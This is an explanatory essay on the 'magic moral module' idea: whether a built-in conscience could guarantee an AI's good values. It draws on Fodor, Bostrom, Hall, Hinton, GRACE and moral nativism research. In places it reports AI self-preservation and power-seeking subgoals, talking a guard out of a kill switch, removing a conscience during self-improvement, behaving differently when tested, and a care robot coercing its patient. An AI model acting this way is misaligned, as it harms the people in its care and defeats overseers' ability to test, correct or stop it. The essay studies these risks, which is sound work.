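# The "magic moral module" hypothesis: could a built-in component guarantee an AI's good values?

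## What is a moral module, and what would it have to guarantee?

A moral module is a distinct part of a mind or machine that makes moral judgments or motivates moral behavior, separate from its general intelligence. The magic moral module hypothesis holds that designers could build such a part, something like a conscience, into an artificial intelligence, and that it would stay in place and keep the whole system's values good even as the rest of the system grew more intelligent than any human.

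"Magic moral module" is a descriptive label for a family of ideas. The word "magic" is used because people credit the component with an effect before anyone has explained how it produces that effect. Related ideas have serious defenders. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on machine ethics, calls ethics "a separate module in the human mind" in the Foresight Institute's *Superhuman psychopaths*, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed machines with a fixed "intrinsic cost", a built-in score comparable to pain or hunger.

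In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revives computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that programmers give to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. The same test should apply to a box marked CONSCIENCE on a design diagram.

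### A care robot with a harm score

Suppose a household care robot looks after an elderly woman in her own home. It is a learning system, so most of its behaviour comes from data and feedback rather than rules written by a programmer. Its world model represents the state of the house and predicts what each action will lead to. Its planner searches for actions whose predicted results score well. Rewards raise a result's score and penalties lower it. The candidate moral module is a special penalty the designers have added, a "harm score" that rates how bad each predicted result would be for the woman.

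For example, suppose the woman refuses her evening pill and the planner is comparing two plans (the scores are invented). Sitting with her and asking again in an hour scores 6 for getting the medicine taken and 0 for harm. Holding her wrist and pushing the pill into her mouth scores 10 for the medicine and 3 for harm. The planner multiplies the harm score by a weight and subtracts the result from the medicine score. With a weight of 1, the gentle plan gets 6 and the forcible plan gets 7, so the robot grabs her wrist. With a weight of 2, the forcible plan drops to 4, so the robot sits with her and waits. An absolute ban on harm would also rule out the forcible plan, but it would prevent the robot from ever changing a dressing on a sore leg, because that hurts.

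Getting the robot to choose correctly in such cases is a small instance of the alignment problem. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad define this as the problem of ensuring that AI systems are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values. Value loading is the part of alignment work that gives the machine the intended values, so that it acts on them and does not merely know them.

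The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists eight methods of value loading in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the first five: programmers write the values out by hand; they breed digital agents and select the well-behaved ones; they reward good behaviour (reinforcement learning); they copy the machinery by which humans pick up values from experience; or they start the system on simple goals and replace them with better ones once its concepts are rich enough. The sixth is value learning, in which the system treats human feedback as evidence about a target that it does not yet fully know. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates how this differs from reinforcement learning with an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner may try to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner gains nothing by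 tricking the owner into saying it, because a trick makes the word weaker evidence about the target. The last two methods, covered in *Superintelligence 22*, are adjusting the motives of a digitally copied human brain and designing an institution of several agents whose joint behaviour is good. A moral module would hold values after they are loaded, so it would still need a method like these to supply them. A hand-written harm score relies on the first method, which *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) quotes Bostrom as calling "hopelessly out of reach" for goals as complex as human ones. A harm score that engineers train on people's verdicts relies on learning and has the same problems as learning.

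### What Fodor meant by a module

The word "module" has associations from the philosophy of mind, where Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) used it for specialised systems such as those that handle vision and parse speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks of a module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, runs whether or not the person wants it to, and finishes within about half a second. Its inner workings are mostly closed to introspection, and its outputs are fairly simple. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic timetable. The ninth and most important mark is what Fodor called informational encapsulation, which means that while the module works, it can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not what the rest of the mind knows.

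His stock example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because the visual system has no access to that knowledge.

A conscience built this way would appeal to someone who worries about AI because no clever argument could change its judgments. If the planner came up with an ingenious case for forcing pills on people, the harm score would stay at 3, just as the lines go on looking unequal. But the same isolation would keep out information the module needs, since any fact in the world model might affect whether an action is harmful. Whether locking the front door at night harms the woman depends on whether she has dementia, whether she has asked for it, whether there is another way out in a fire, and what her doctor wrote last week.

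Fodor called a process "isotropic" when anything the thinker knows could in principle bear on the answer, and he argued that forming beliefs is isotropic. An encapsulated system cannot do a job that may need any fact the thinker knows, so he concluded that the mind's central systems, those for settling beliefs and for practical reasoning, are not modules. Moral judgement looks much more like practical reasoning than like seeing lines.

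Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who thinks the whole mind is modular, drops encapsulation from the definition of a module. He counts any processing system as a module if it has its own function and can be isolated from the rest. Such a system can use some outside information, but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't refute Fodor's argument, since it shows only that central systems might be modular in some other sense. The care robot's harm score is hard to corrupt if it is a module in Fodor's sense, but it often lacks relevant information. A module in Carruthers's sense can use the doctor's note, but then anything that corrupts the robot's world model can also corrupt the harm score.

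### Five conditions

A module of either kind has to do several things at once to guarantee good values. It can easily do some of them without the others, as the robot example shows.

1. *Separateness*: the system contains a distinct part that does the moral work. This fails if "harm" is only a label on one output of the same network that picks the plans, so that each adjustment to the planning shifts the harm score too.
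2. *Content*: the part holds the right values. This fails if the designers defined harm as bodily injury, and the robot reads the woman's private letters aloud to her visitors at a harm score of zero.
3. *Recognition*: the part can tell which situations its values apply to. This fails if the harm score rates suffocation as terrible but the world model represents a woman trapped under her blankets as a neatly made bed.
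4. *Authority*: the part governs what the system does. This fails if the weight on harm is 1 and the robot grabs her wrist.
5. *Persistence*: the part survives learning and self-change. This fails if a software update that rewards punctual medication gradually shrinks the weight from 2 to 1.

In a more dramatic version of the last failure, which Hall raises in a Lifeboat Foundation report, self-improving AIs might remove a conscience or build successors without one.

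Without recognition, perfect content would not rescue the woman under the blankets, and even perfect content and recognition together would not stop a planner that gives harm too little weight. Still, people new to the idea usually worry about content, since philosophers have argued over it for millennia.

In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a moral module could easily be kept separate from the rest of an AI. They reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and asked what the papers imply for teams that use such agents to write software. They point out that many of an agent's ethical choices look like technical details. An agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the app keeps people's data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether a blind user can use the new screen. They conclude that ethical concerns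 in software work do not separate out into a module of their own.

They are criticising how teams organise their work, and an engineer could reply that a harm score that rates every plan, even the dull ones, is designed to miss nothing. That seems right, but a part that must assess every plan, including how fast the robot approaches someone with poor hearing from behind, needs to understand nearly everything the planner understands. It starts to look like a second general intelligence, and the designers would have to explain how they made it good.

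### Inside the agent or outside it

Engineers can put a moral component inside the agent's decision process or outside it. An inner module, such as the harm score, changes which plan the agent ranks highest. An outside filter screens what the agent has already chosen and leaves its aims unchanged. Suppose the robot has no harm score, only a device that cuts power to the arm when its grip gets too tight. The forcible plan still scores highest. When the device blocks it, the planner picks the best plan that the device allows, which may be to crush the pill into the woman's soup.

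Chatbot guardrails fit neither description neatly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes developers teaching the model to reject requests that go against accepted norms. Guardrails taught this way are part of the agent's own behaviour, but not a separate part of the agent.

One recent design has both a filter and an inner module, which is called the "Moral Module". Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that current agents flatten moral and practical reasoning into a single opaque function, which nobody can inspect, contest or check piece by piece. They split the agent into three parts. The Moral Module applies explicit, prioritized rules to the situation and derives which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be almost any existing agent, picks a concrete action within those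 limits. A Guard then checks the action and blocks it if it falls outside them. A Moral Advisor, who may be a human overseer or a committee, corrects the rules when something goes wrong.

The worked example for the Moral Module is an AI therapist. The module starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The module classes his location as private, so the system protects it and does nothing. The advisor has to add a third rule, that the system should report foreseeable harm, and rank it above privacy. Next the patient sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The reporting rule now conflicts with the rule about wishes, and neither has priority. The module passes both options to the decision-making module, which may weigh the real risk to the patient but may also consider its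 own practical objective.

GRACE meets the separateness condition by construction. The first message exposed a gap in content, and the second shows how such a gap leads to a loss of authority, because the other part decides whatever the moral rules don't cover. Jahn and colleagues write that hard guarantees are difficult or impossible for the decision-making module in advanced agents. They rely instead on the Guard, whose check may be exact in simple settings and "probabilistic at best" in others. Two proof-of-concept versions exist, but GRACE has not yet been fully evaluated.

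### A guarantee or a help

The strong claim is that a moral module ensures good values in every situation the system meets, and the weak claim is that it makes good values more likely. Even a very reliable component can fall short of the strong claim. Suppose the care robot faces 200 choices a day in which it could do some harm, and its harm score gets 99.9% of them right. The robot would still go wrong about 73 times a year. Most of those mistakes might be trivial, but a guarantee has to rule out the serious ones.

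The weak claim has experimental support. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) discusses tests that Pan and colleagues ran on 134 text-based adventure games, in which players often do better by lying, stealing or killing. Pan's team trained an agent to collect as many achievements as it could, then attached an "artificial conscience", a separate language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgments. For each available action, this model takes a short sentence, such as one about smuggling a book out of a shop, and returns an immorality score. The higher the score, the lower the reward the agent expects from that action, which is almost exactly how the care robot's harm score works.

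The agent with the conscience behaved better than the plain agent on ten of the thirteen kinds of wrongdoing that the researchers tracked, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the training examples never clearly marked white lies and lies of omission as wrong, which would be a failure of content. They also allow that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option. The conscience's authority is limited too. It lowers the expected reward for a bad act without forbidding it, so the agent can still choose the act if the reward is large enough.

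In the same tests, agents that ran on a large language model had no separate conscience and received only a written instruction to play morally. With that instruction, they improved on every kind of wrongdoing except deception, where they got marginally worse. The two kinds of agent are too different to show which method works better, but a separate moral part is evidently not the only way to get better conduct.

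Swoboda and Lauwaert conclude that AI can embody moral values, and the results support that conclusion. The strong claim requires much more, because all five conditions must hold together. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of each condition, and suppose the conditions are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in another. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. To be 90% sure that all five hold, the engineers would have to be about 98% sure of each.

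These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Independence is also an assumption, and a doubtful one. Without it, five conditions that are each 90% likely could all hold with any probability from 50% to 90%. The probability is 90% if the failures always coincide and 50% if they never overlap, because the five 10% risks then add up. A careful team would probably get several conditions right together, which raises the probability. The trade-off in Fodor's kind of module lowers it, because the isolation that protects a harm score from corruption also keeps out the facts it needs to recognise harm.

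## Why would an AI need a separate moral part at all?

The argument for a moral module usually starts from the claim that a machine could get better at predicting and planning without getting any nicer. If that's true, its good behaviour has to come from something other than its intelligence, and a part built for the purpose is one candidate. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, and J. Storrs Hall both argue roughly this way, although they want to build quite different things. Some philosophers reject the premise because they think a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous might also be intelligent enough to work out how to behave.

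### A conscience that works like grammar

Hall (2000) argues in *Ethics for Machines* that people pick up morality much as they pick up the grammar of their own language, which most people follow without ever studying it. On his account, inborn brain structures predispose a child to learn some moral code and limit which codes the child can learn, while culture supplies the code. That would explain why moral codes differ between societies but still have a lot in common.

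Hall thinks intelligence can't do the job of a moral code, because the point of a moral code is to make people act against their self-interest and common sense. Suppose two villages fish the same lake (the figures are invented). If both hold back, each lands 3 tonnes a year. If only one holds back, it lands nothing and the greedy village lands 5. If both are greedy, the stock shrinks and each lands 1. Whatever its neighbour does, a village lands more this year by being greedy, either 5 tonnes instead of 3 or 1 instead of none. Two villages that calculate correctly therefore get 1 tonne each, while two that follow an old taboo against overfishing get 3 each, even though nobody can justify the taboo.

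Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, since it only makes the villagers surer that 5 is more than 3. Hall proposes that evolution got around the problem with a moral sense that lies beyond general intelligence and partly controls it. People inherited a tendency to follow rules and punish those who break them, and groups with useful rules grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators. He writes that "the codes are smarter than the people are", because the codes evolved to handle long-term effects that nobody understood.

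In 2000 Hall took fifty years of slow, frustrating work on getting computers to understand language as a warning about how hard machine ethics might be. Computers now handle language very well, and nobody had to give them a special component for grammar. Hinton explains why in an interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He calls the old approach, which turned sentences into symbols and manipulated them by rules, "completely wrong". Today's networks learn features of words and how those features interact, and store all of it in the strengths of their connections. If moral codes resemble grammars, a general learner might absorb them from text too, without a separate moral part.

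Hall thinks morality needs a more involved mechanism than other learned habits, one that can overrule self-interest, because a moral rule often requires something that people would rather not do. Speakers give up nothing by following grammar, and it matters little whether they say "red" or "rouge" as long as they agree. A machine that had learned every moral code from text might know them as an anthropologist knows the taboos of a people she studies, able to predict what will offend whom without feeling bound by any of it. So learning from text may supply the content of moral rules and some ability to recognize when they apply. Hall's case for a separate part is mostly that those rules also need authority over self-interest.

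Hall restated that case in his later post for the Foresight Institute, after the futurist Michael Anissimov took him to believe that superintelligence would acquire good morals automatically. Hall replied that somebody has to design and build the conscience first. He added that human conscience is tied to physical signals and responses that make each person part of a larger social mind, so studying it in one isolated mind would be like studying language by following Robinson Crusoe around. He also wrote that building machines with better consciences than ours looks "depressingly easy", which seems hard to reconcile with his remark in the same post that a human conscience is remarkably complex.

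### What Hall's conscience would leave out

Hall thinks it would be a mistake to give machines a conscience that puts humans first. If programmers simply order machines to treat humans as a special case, he argues, machines smarter than the programmers will get around the order through a loophole, reinterpretation or reprogramming. He expects them to throw out any moral theory that is "obviously rigged for our benefit". The care robot's harm score, which protects one particular woman, looks like the kind of instruction he distrusts. He wants to give machines a universal ethics that is as valuable to them as it is to us, and he hopes for "superethical" machines that surpass people morally as well as intellectually. He thinks we have a duty to build such machines if we can.

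Hall judges a moral code by whether it makes the society that follows it prosper, which includes growing in numbers and military strength. The gap in this plan is that a code could pass that test in a society of machines and do nothing for humans. The taboo benefits both villages because each could ruin the other's catch. The woman the care robot looks after has no such power over it, and humans might have none over superintelligent machines. Hall may be right that morally superior machines would look after us anyway, but his argument from cooperation is weakest in the case people worry about, where one side has nothing to bargain with.

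The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss objects in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall never clearly defines or justifies this goal, which Voss calls "group dynamism", and that Hall confuses describing morality with prescribing it. That seems fair, since a moral code may have helped a group win its wars and still be a bad code.

Voss also defends self-interest and common sense, which he thinks Hall condemns too quickly. He believes people can derive a morality rationally, and accuses Hall of missing how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness. The fishing villages can also illustrate his side. A clever villager could see that next year's catch depends on this year's restraint and propose a treaty with fines for overfishing, which would get both villages their 3 tonnes without a taboo.

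Hall partly concedes the point. Once machines are as smart as people, he writes, they will see why creatures like them need morality, and they will thank us for their consciences instead of trying to get around them. But a machine that sees this is using its general intelligence to do much of what Hall wanted the conscience to do. He could reply that the machine still needs the conscience when it is tempted, much as a person who sees why promises matter may still want to break one. That reply is reasonable, but it means the module supports good judgment and no longer replaces it.

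### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton wants to build in a motive, whereas Hall wants to build in a capacity for learning and obeying rules. Hinton proposed this in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. In *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reports his argument that any smart agent will quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. An agent can't finish any task once someone has switched it off. So for Hinton, intelligence fails to supply morality and also produces motives that compete with it.

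He then looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and he found only a baby and its mother. He told Zhao that a huge amount of evolution went into this arrangement. The mother can't bear the baby's crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He wants developers to build machines that care about us as a mother does, more than they care about themselves. He expects technology bosses to dislike the plan, because they picture AI as a brilliant assistant who does all the work while they take the credit.

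Hinton would rather shape an AI's motives than try to limit what it can do, because he doesn't think outside controls would hold. For example, a machine much more persuasive than any human could talk a guard out of using a kill switch.

He also treats making a machine not want power as "more or less independent" of making it smarter. He proposes that research institutes in different countries test methods on their own best systems and share the results without revealing how those systems work. For this to work, the caring must be separable enough from the rest of the machine that a method developed on one system also works on a rival's. This assumes that motives and intelligence can vary independently, but it falls short of the separateness condition because a training method could work across systems without producing a distinct part in any of them.

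The example of the mother shows that a drive to protect a weaker being can govern a stronger one. But it is only one kind of case, and both parties in it are human. It gives little reason to expect that engineers will succeed in building such a drive into an AI, and Hinton said, according to Entrepreneur, that he didn't know how to do it technically.

The example of mothers and babies doesn't support a guarantee either, because some mothers neglect or harm their babies. Hinton's plan also allows for failures, so it isn't a guarantee. He said in Las Vegas that "most" of the AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, and he told Zhao that other AI mothers would have to control any that went rogue.

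### Can a machine without hormones care?

The philosopher Paul Thagard finds the proposal implausible because AI lacks the biochemistry underlying the emotions that maternal care requires. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* reports and agrees with his argument, but adds that the chemistry of emotions is not the whole issue. In animals, according to illuminem, hormones such as prolactin and oxytocin, together with changes in the brain, turn adults who would avoid infants into adults who find them irresistible.

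The standard reply to the claim that care needs these particular chemicals is that the pattern of operations is what counts, and many different physical systems can carry out the same pattern. Hall's essay makes this point about computers in general. If the hormones help by making a cry hard to ignore and a contented baby rewarding, a program could in principle do the same. But nobody has a full list of what the hormones do, so an engineer who accepts the reply still doesn't know what to copy. Thagard's objection therefore seems to be a fairly strong reason to doubt that anyone will build maternal AI soon, but a weak argument that it is impossible.

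*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* also suggests that an attentive AI is easier to conceive than a maternal one. The care robot is attentive if it notices at three in the morning that the woman's breathing has changed and calls a doctor. It doesn't have to love her or feel anything at all. Maternal love would add a reason to keep paying attention when another goal pulled the robot away, so the question is again which goal has authority.

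Other critics object to the values a maternal machine would have. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, ABC 17 News reports. In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) objects to the dated picture of motherhood and asks for governance and accountability instead. Yann LeCun accepted the general idea of built-in drives but wanted engineers to hardwire simpler ones, such as empathy and submission to humans.

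Li's point about agency is the most damaging one for a moral module. Parents constantly overrule babies, usually for good reasons. A perfectly maternal care robot might treat the old woman's refusal of her pill as a mother treats a toddler's, and find a way to make her take it. The robot would have plenty of authority and persistence, but the wrong values.

Hinton seems aware of the danger. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission required it. He added that a system so much smarter than us would often take control anyway, because that is how to get things done. Hinton might accept this in exchange for survival, since he thinks the alternative to a machine that parents us is one that replaces us. Li would presumably reply that there are other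 options.

### Hinton's doubts in October 2026

Hinton returned to the subject at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, opens with his old comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners, then raises the question of whether the solution could be something like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, quotes him telling *The Telegraph*, "We should make them so they really care about us," and that otherwise "we're toast". Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, reports his complaint that almost nobody is working on the problem.

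In Tenerife, he also questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once the system could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which summarises EFE's reporting. He had sounded more confident ten months earlier, when he told Zhao that a caring AI could rewrite its code to stop caring but "won't want to", just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, because their children would suffer.

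Both statements can be true, because a machine that really cared about people might choose to keep caring, while developers might still fail to build a machine that cares so robustly. EconoTimes reports the remark second-hand, so it is weak evidence that Hinton has changed his mind. But Hinton, the best-known advocate of a built-in protective drive, apparently considers it an open question whether the drive would last, so he isn't offering a guarantee.

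Hinton also said in October that today's AI is already conscious. His evidence is that some models detect when researchers are testing them and behave differently. Fabbretti points out that a pattern learned in training could explain this without any inner experience. Under either explanation, the behavior is a problem for Hinton's own proposal. Developers will have to test whether a machine really cares about people, and a machine that can detect the test may behave well only while the test lasts.

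### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Hall and Hinton both assume that intelligence alone won't make a machine good. People usually defend this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

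The care robot can illustrate the thesis under that definition. Suppose a thief steals it and replaces its score with the amount of money it can extract from the woman's bank account. Everything the robot knows about her, such as when she gets confused, whom she trusts and which letters she leaves unopened, would then help it rob her, and a more intelligent robot would do so more efficiently.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* in 2013 by asking what would follow if it were false. There would have to be some goal that no highly capable agent could have. A human society that badly wanted to build a highly capable agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. All this is very hard to believe about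 a goal as simple as making paperclips. Armstrong sets aside a few special cases, including goals too complex for any real agent to hold and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.

Armstrong's argument establishes a possibility, and I can't see a good way around it for simple goals.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely. The society in his example is trying to build an agent with goal G, whereas the makers of a care robot are trying not to. The thesis would still be true if intelligence usually came with decency and only a determined effort could separate them. But because bad goals are possible, we can't rely on intelligence to guarantee good ones.

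The thief also had an easy job because the care robot keeps its score separate from its world model. If a system learns its knowledge and its goals together, the two might be harder to separate. The moral philosopher Peter Railton suggests something similar in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), arguing that ethical sensitivity and sensitivity to evidence develop together. A learner living among people has to find out what they want, what hurts them and when they will cooperate, and moral judgment depends on the same facts. For example, a robot that can't tell fear from stubbornness will be bad at both caring for patients and predicting what they will do.

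This makes it likely that capable machines will notice morally important features of a situation, at least if they learn among people. It is much weaker evidence of what they will do with that knowledge, since a good confidence trickster is also very sensitive to other people's fears and hopes. Ma reports an example from Hinton that separates noticing what matters from acting on it. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But Hinton thinks extra intelligence might make us safer only if our well-being is the machine's main concern, and he says that at present its main concern is whatever goal people give it.

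Petersen goes further than Railton in *Superintelligence as superethical*. If programmers can't write out human-friendly goals by hand, a machine has to learn them, and Petersen argues that learning one's own final goals means reasoning about them. For example, a robot that aims to keep the woman "well" has to decide whether a month of enforced bed rest would count. He then argues that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that no sharp line divides one agent's goals from another's. Today's robot already plans on behalf of next year's robot, which will have different software and perhaps somewhat different aims. If its reasoning can include those aims, it could include other people's too, and reasoning that includes everyone's aims begins to look like ethics.

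The argument is ingenious, but both steps are open to doubt. The first doesn't apply to a machine with a simple final goal, because such a machine has little to work out. The second is doubtful because a blurred distinction can still matter, as the one between warm and scalding water does to a nurse running a bath. A machine could notice that the boundary between its goals and ours is blurred and still favour its own. Petersen claims only that a superintelligence's reasoning could be ethical in this way. He gives some reason to be less pessimistic about machines that learn complex goals, but none to expect every superintelligence to be ethical.

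Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related difficulty in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that people who fear superintelligence rely on two notions of intelligence. The machine is supposed to be generally intelligent, able to think about anything, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only the skill of finding means to given ends. A machine that could think about anything could presumably think about whether its goals were good.

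Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) seems to give the right reply. Dung argues that people who link intelligence to moral reasoning have misread the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The claim is about which goals a system has, and a system can be very good at moral reasoning without having moral goals. It might correctly conclude that its goals are immoral and keep pursuing them, because it never had the goal of being moral.

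Dung also considers an argument from metaethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation against it. The second claim is called moral internalism. A superintelligence would discover the moral truths and, it seems, would have to act on them. Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, because on the usual versions a moral judgment brings some motivation, which a stronger motive can outweigh. A smoker who is motivated to quit may still light a cigarette. Dung adds that the current state of AI research gives further reasons to think that a superintelligence could have bad goals. He concludes that a superintelligence isn't *necessarily* moral, so Railton and Petersen could still be right about many of the machines that people will build.

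So Hall and Hinton have good grounds for saying that designers must supply good motives rather than wait for intelligence to produce them. But this doesn't show that the motives need a separate part. Designers might use training to spread them through the whole system, and Hinton recommends a method of this kind alongside his proposal to give AI maternal instincts. He told Zhao that developers should choose training data much more carefully, just as he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers before the child had a strong moral sense. He thinks this would make AI less dangerous but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Hall expects a separate part mainly because he believes humans have one.

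## Do humans have a moral module?

Hall compares the conscience to an inborn capacity for grammar, and many others also think that part of human morality is inborn. Moral nativism is the view that humans are born with some specifically moral mental equipment. Everyone agrees that babies are born able to feel distress and learn from punishment. Those abilities help with morality, but they aren't specifically moral, because they also help a child learn things like avoiding hot stoves.

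An engineer who wants to copy the human conscience needs it to be a separate part, but an inborn ability isn't necessarily separate. A baby's tendency to cry when it hears another baby crying, for example, might be inborn and still belong to its general emotional machinery. A separate part also doesn't have to be inborn. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that specialises in written words, and this specialisation can't have evolved, because writing is only about five thousand years old. So even if nativists are right that morality is inborn, humans may not have the separate moral part that Hall wants.

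### The moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail gives an unusually precise account of what an inborn moral module might contain. People can judge an endless variety of new cases. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) infers from this that they have rules for generating moral judgments, much as a grammar lets a speaker produce new sentences.

His main examples are trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five. But in a large online survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser and his colleagues, about 85% of people said that turning the trolley was permissible, and only about 12% said the same of pushing the man.

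Mikhail explains the gap with two legal rules that people apply without being able to state them. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids deliberate harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented. The principle of double effect permits an otherwise forbidden harm if the harm is only a side effect of pursuing a good that outweighs it and there is no better option. Pushing the man is a battery, and it is the means of saving the five. At the switch, the death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty.

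The footbridge case also involves shoving someone, which might be what upsets people. Hauser's team therefore wrote two more cases in which the bystander only turns a switch and the side track loops back towards the five. In one, the trolley stops because it hits a heavy man, so his body is the means of saving the five. In the other, it stops because it hits a heavy object, and a man standing in front of the object dies as a side effect. About 56% of people permitted the first and 72% the second. Double effect predicts a difference in this direction, but most people still permitted using the man as a means, so the rule against doing so is a weak prohibition.

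Harvard found Hauser guilty of research misconduct in 2010 over other experiments, but the trolley pattern doesn't depend on his data. Edmond Awad and colleagues put similar cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries and reported in 2020 that people in every country approved of the switch more than the push. The approval rates for each varied a lot between countries.

Nativists also point to how little moral instruction children get. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children can learn a language without lessons, and even from poor examples, only because an inborn faculty guides them. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) apply the same reasoning to morality. Although parents tell children not to hit, hardly any explain that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Children still grow up to make judgments that fit this distinction.

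### Several foundations instead of one grammar

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose a handful of moral foundations. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes the original five, which concern harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Throwing away a Bible, for example, hurts nobody but can offend someone's sense of purity. Haidt compares the foundations to taste buds. People everywhere have them but differ in which they care about most, just as some prefer sweet food and others salty.

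If Haidt is right, an engineer copying the human conscience would have to build at least five parts and a way to resolve conflicts between them. For example, the care robot might have to choose between keeping the woman's fall secret out of loyalty to her and calling her doctor out of concern about harm.

### Can emotion and learning do the job?

In his 2008 essay "Is Morality Innate?", the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that none of this requires specifically moral equipment, because children build a moral code out of general abilities. A child who hits her brother sees him cry, faces an angry parent and loses some affection. After enough of this, the thought of hitting makes her feel bad. If she can also understand what other people want and intend, she has most of what she needs for a conscience. Prinz also denies that the instruction is so poor, because parents react differently to hitting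 than to bad table manners, and a child can learn from the difference.

Defenders of moral grammar reply that emotion comes too late in the process. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, report these defenders' argument that moral judgment requires computations about agents and their intentions. People have to work out who pushed whom and why before they can be angry at the man on the footbridge. That seems right, but people also work out who did what and why when they watch football, so the reply doesn't show that the mechanism is specifically moral.

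The argument from limited instruction has also lost some force. Railton (2016) points to remarkable changes in learning theory over the previous two decades. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has used one of the newer ideas to explain how children could learn subtle moral distinctions from crude examples. Suppose a girl is working out whether the rule is "don't cause harm" or "don't cause harm or let it happen", and the second rule can be broken in twice as many ways (the figures are invented). If the second rule were the real one, about half of the scoldings she witnesses should be for letting harm happen. If every scolding is for causing harm, each one doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule. After five scoldings, the odds have shifted by a factor of 32, although no adult has mentioned the distinction.

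The girl does need to understand the difference between causing something and letting it happen before she can choose between the two rules. Something inborn may supply these ideas, but they aren't specific to morality, since they also help her understand things like a leaking tap.

### What babies prefer

If a moral sense is inborn, it might show up before anyone has taught a child much. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported what looked like direct evidence of this. Babies watched a character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. The researchers then offered the babies both characters and recorded which one they reached for. All 12 six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. The six-month-olds' result would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tries.

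The climber bounced when it reached the top, and critics suggested that the babies simply liked the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and concluded that the babies' preference depended on the climber's gaze towards its goal rather than on the bouncing. That would make sense if babies have to see what the climber wants before they can tell who is helping.

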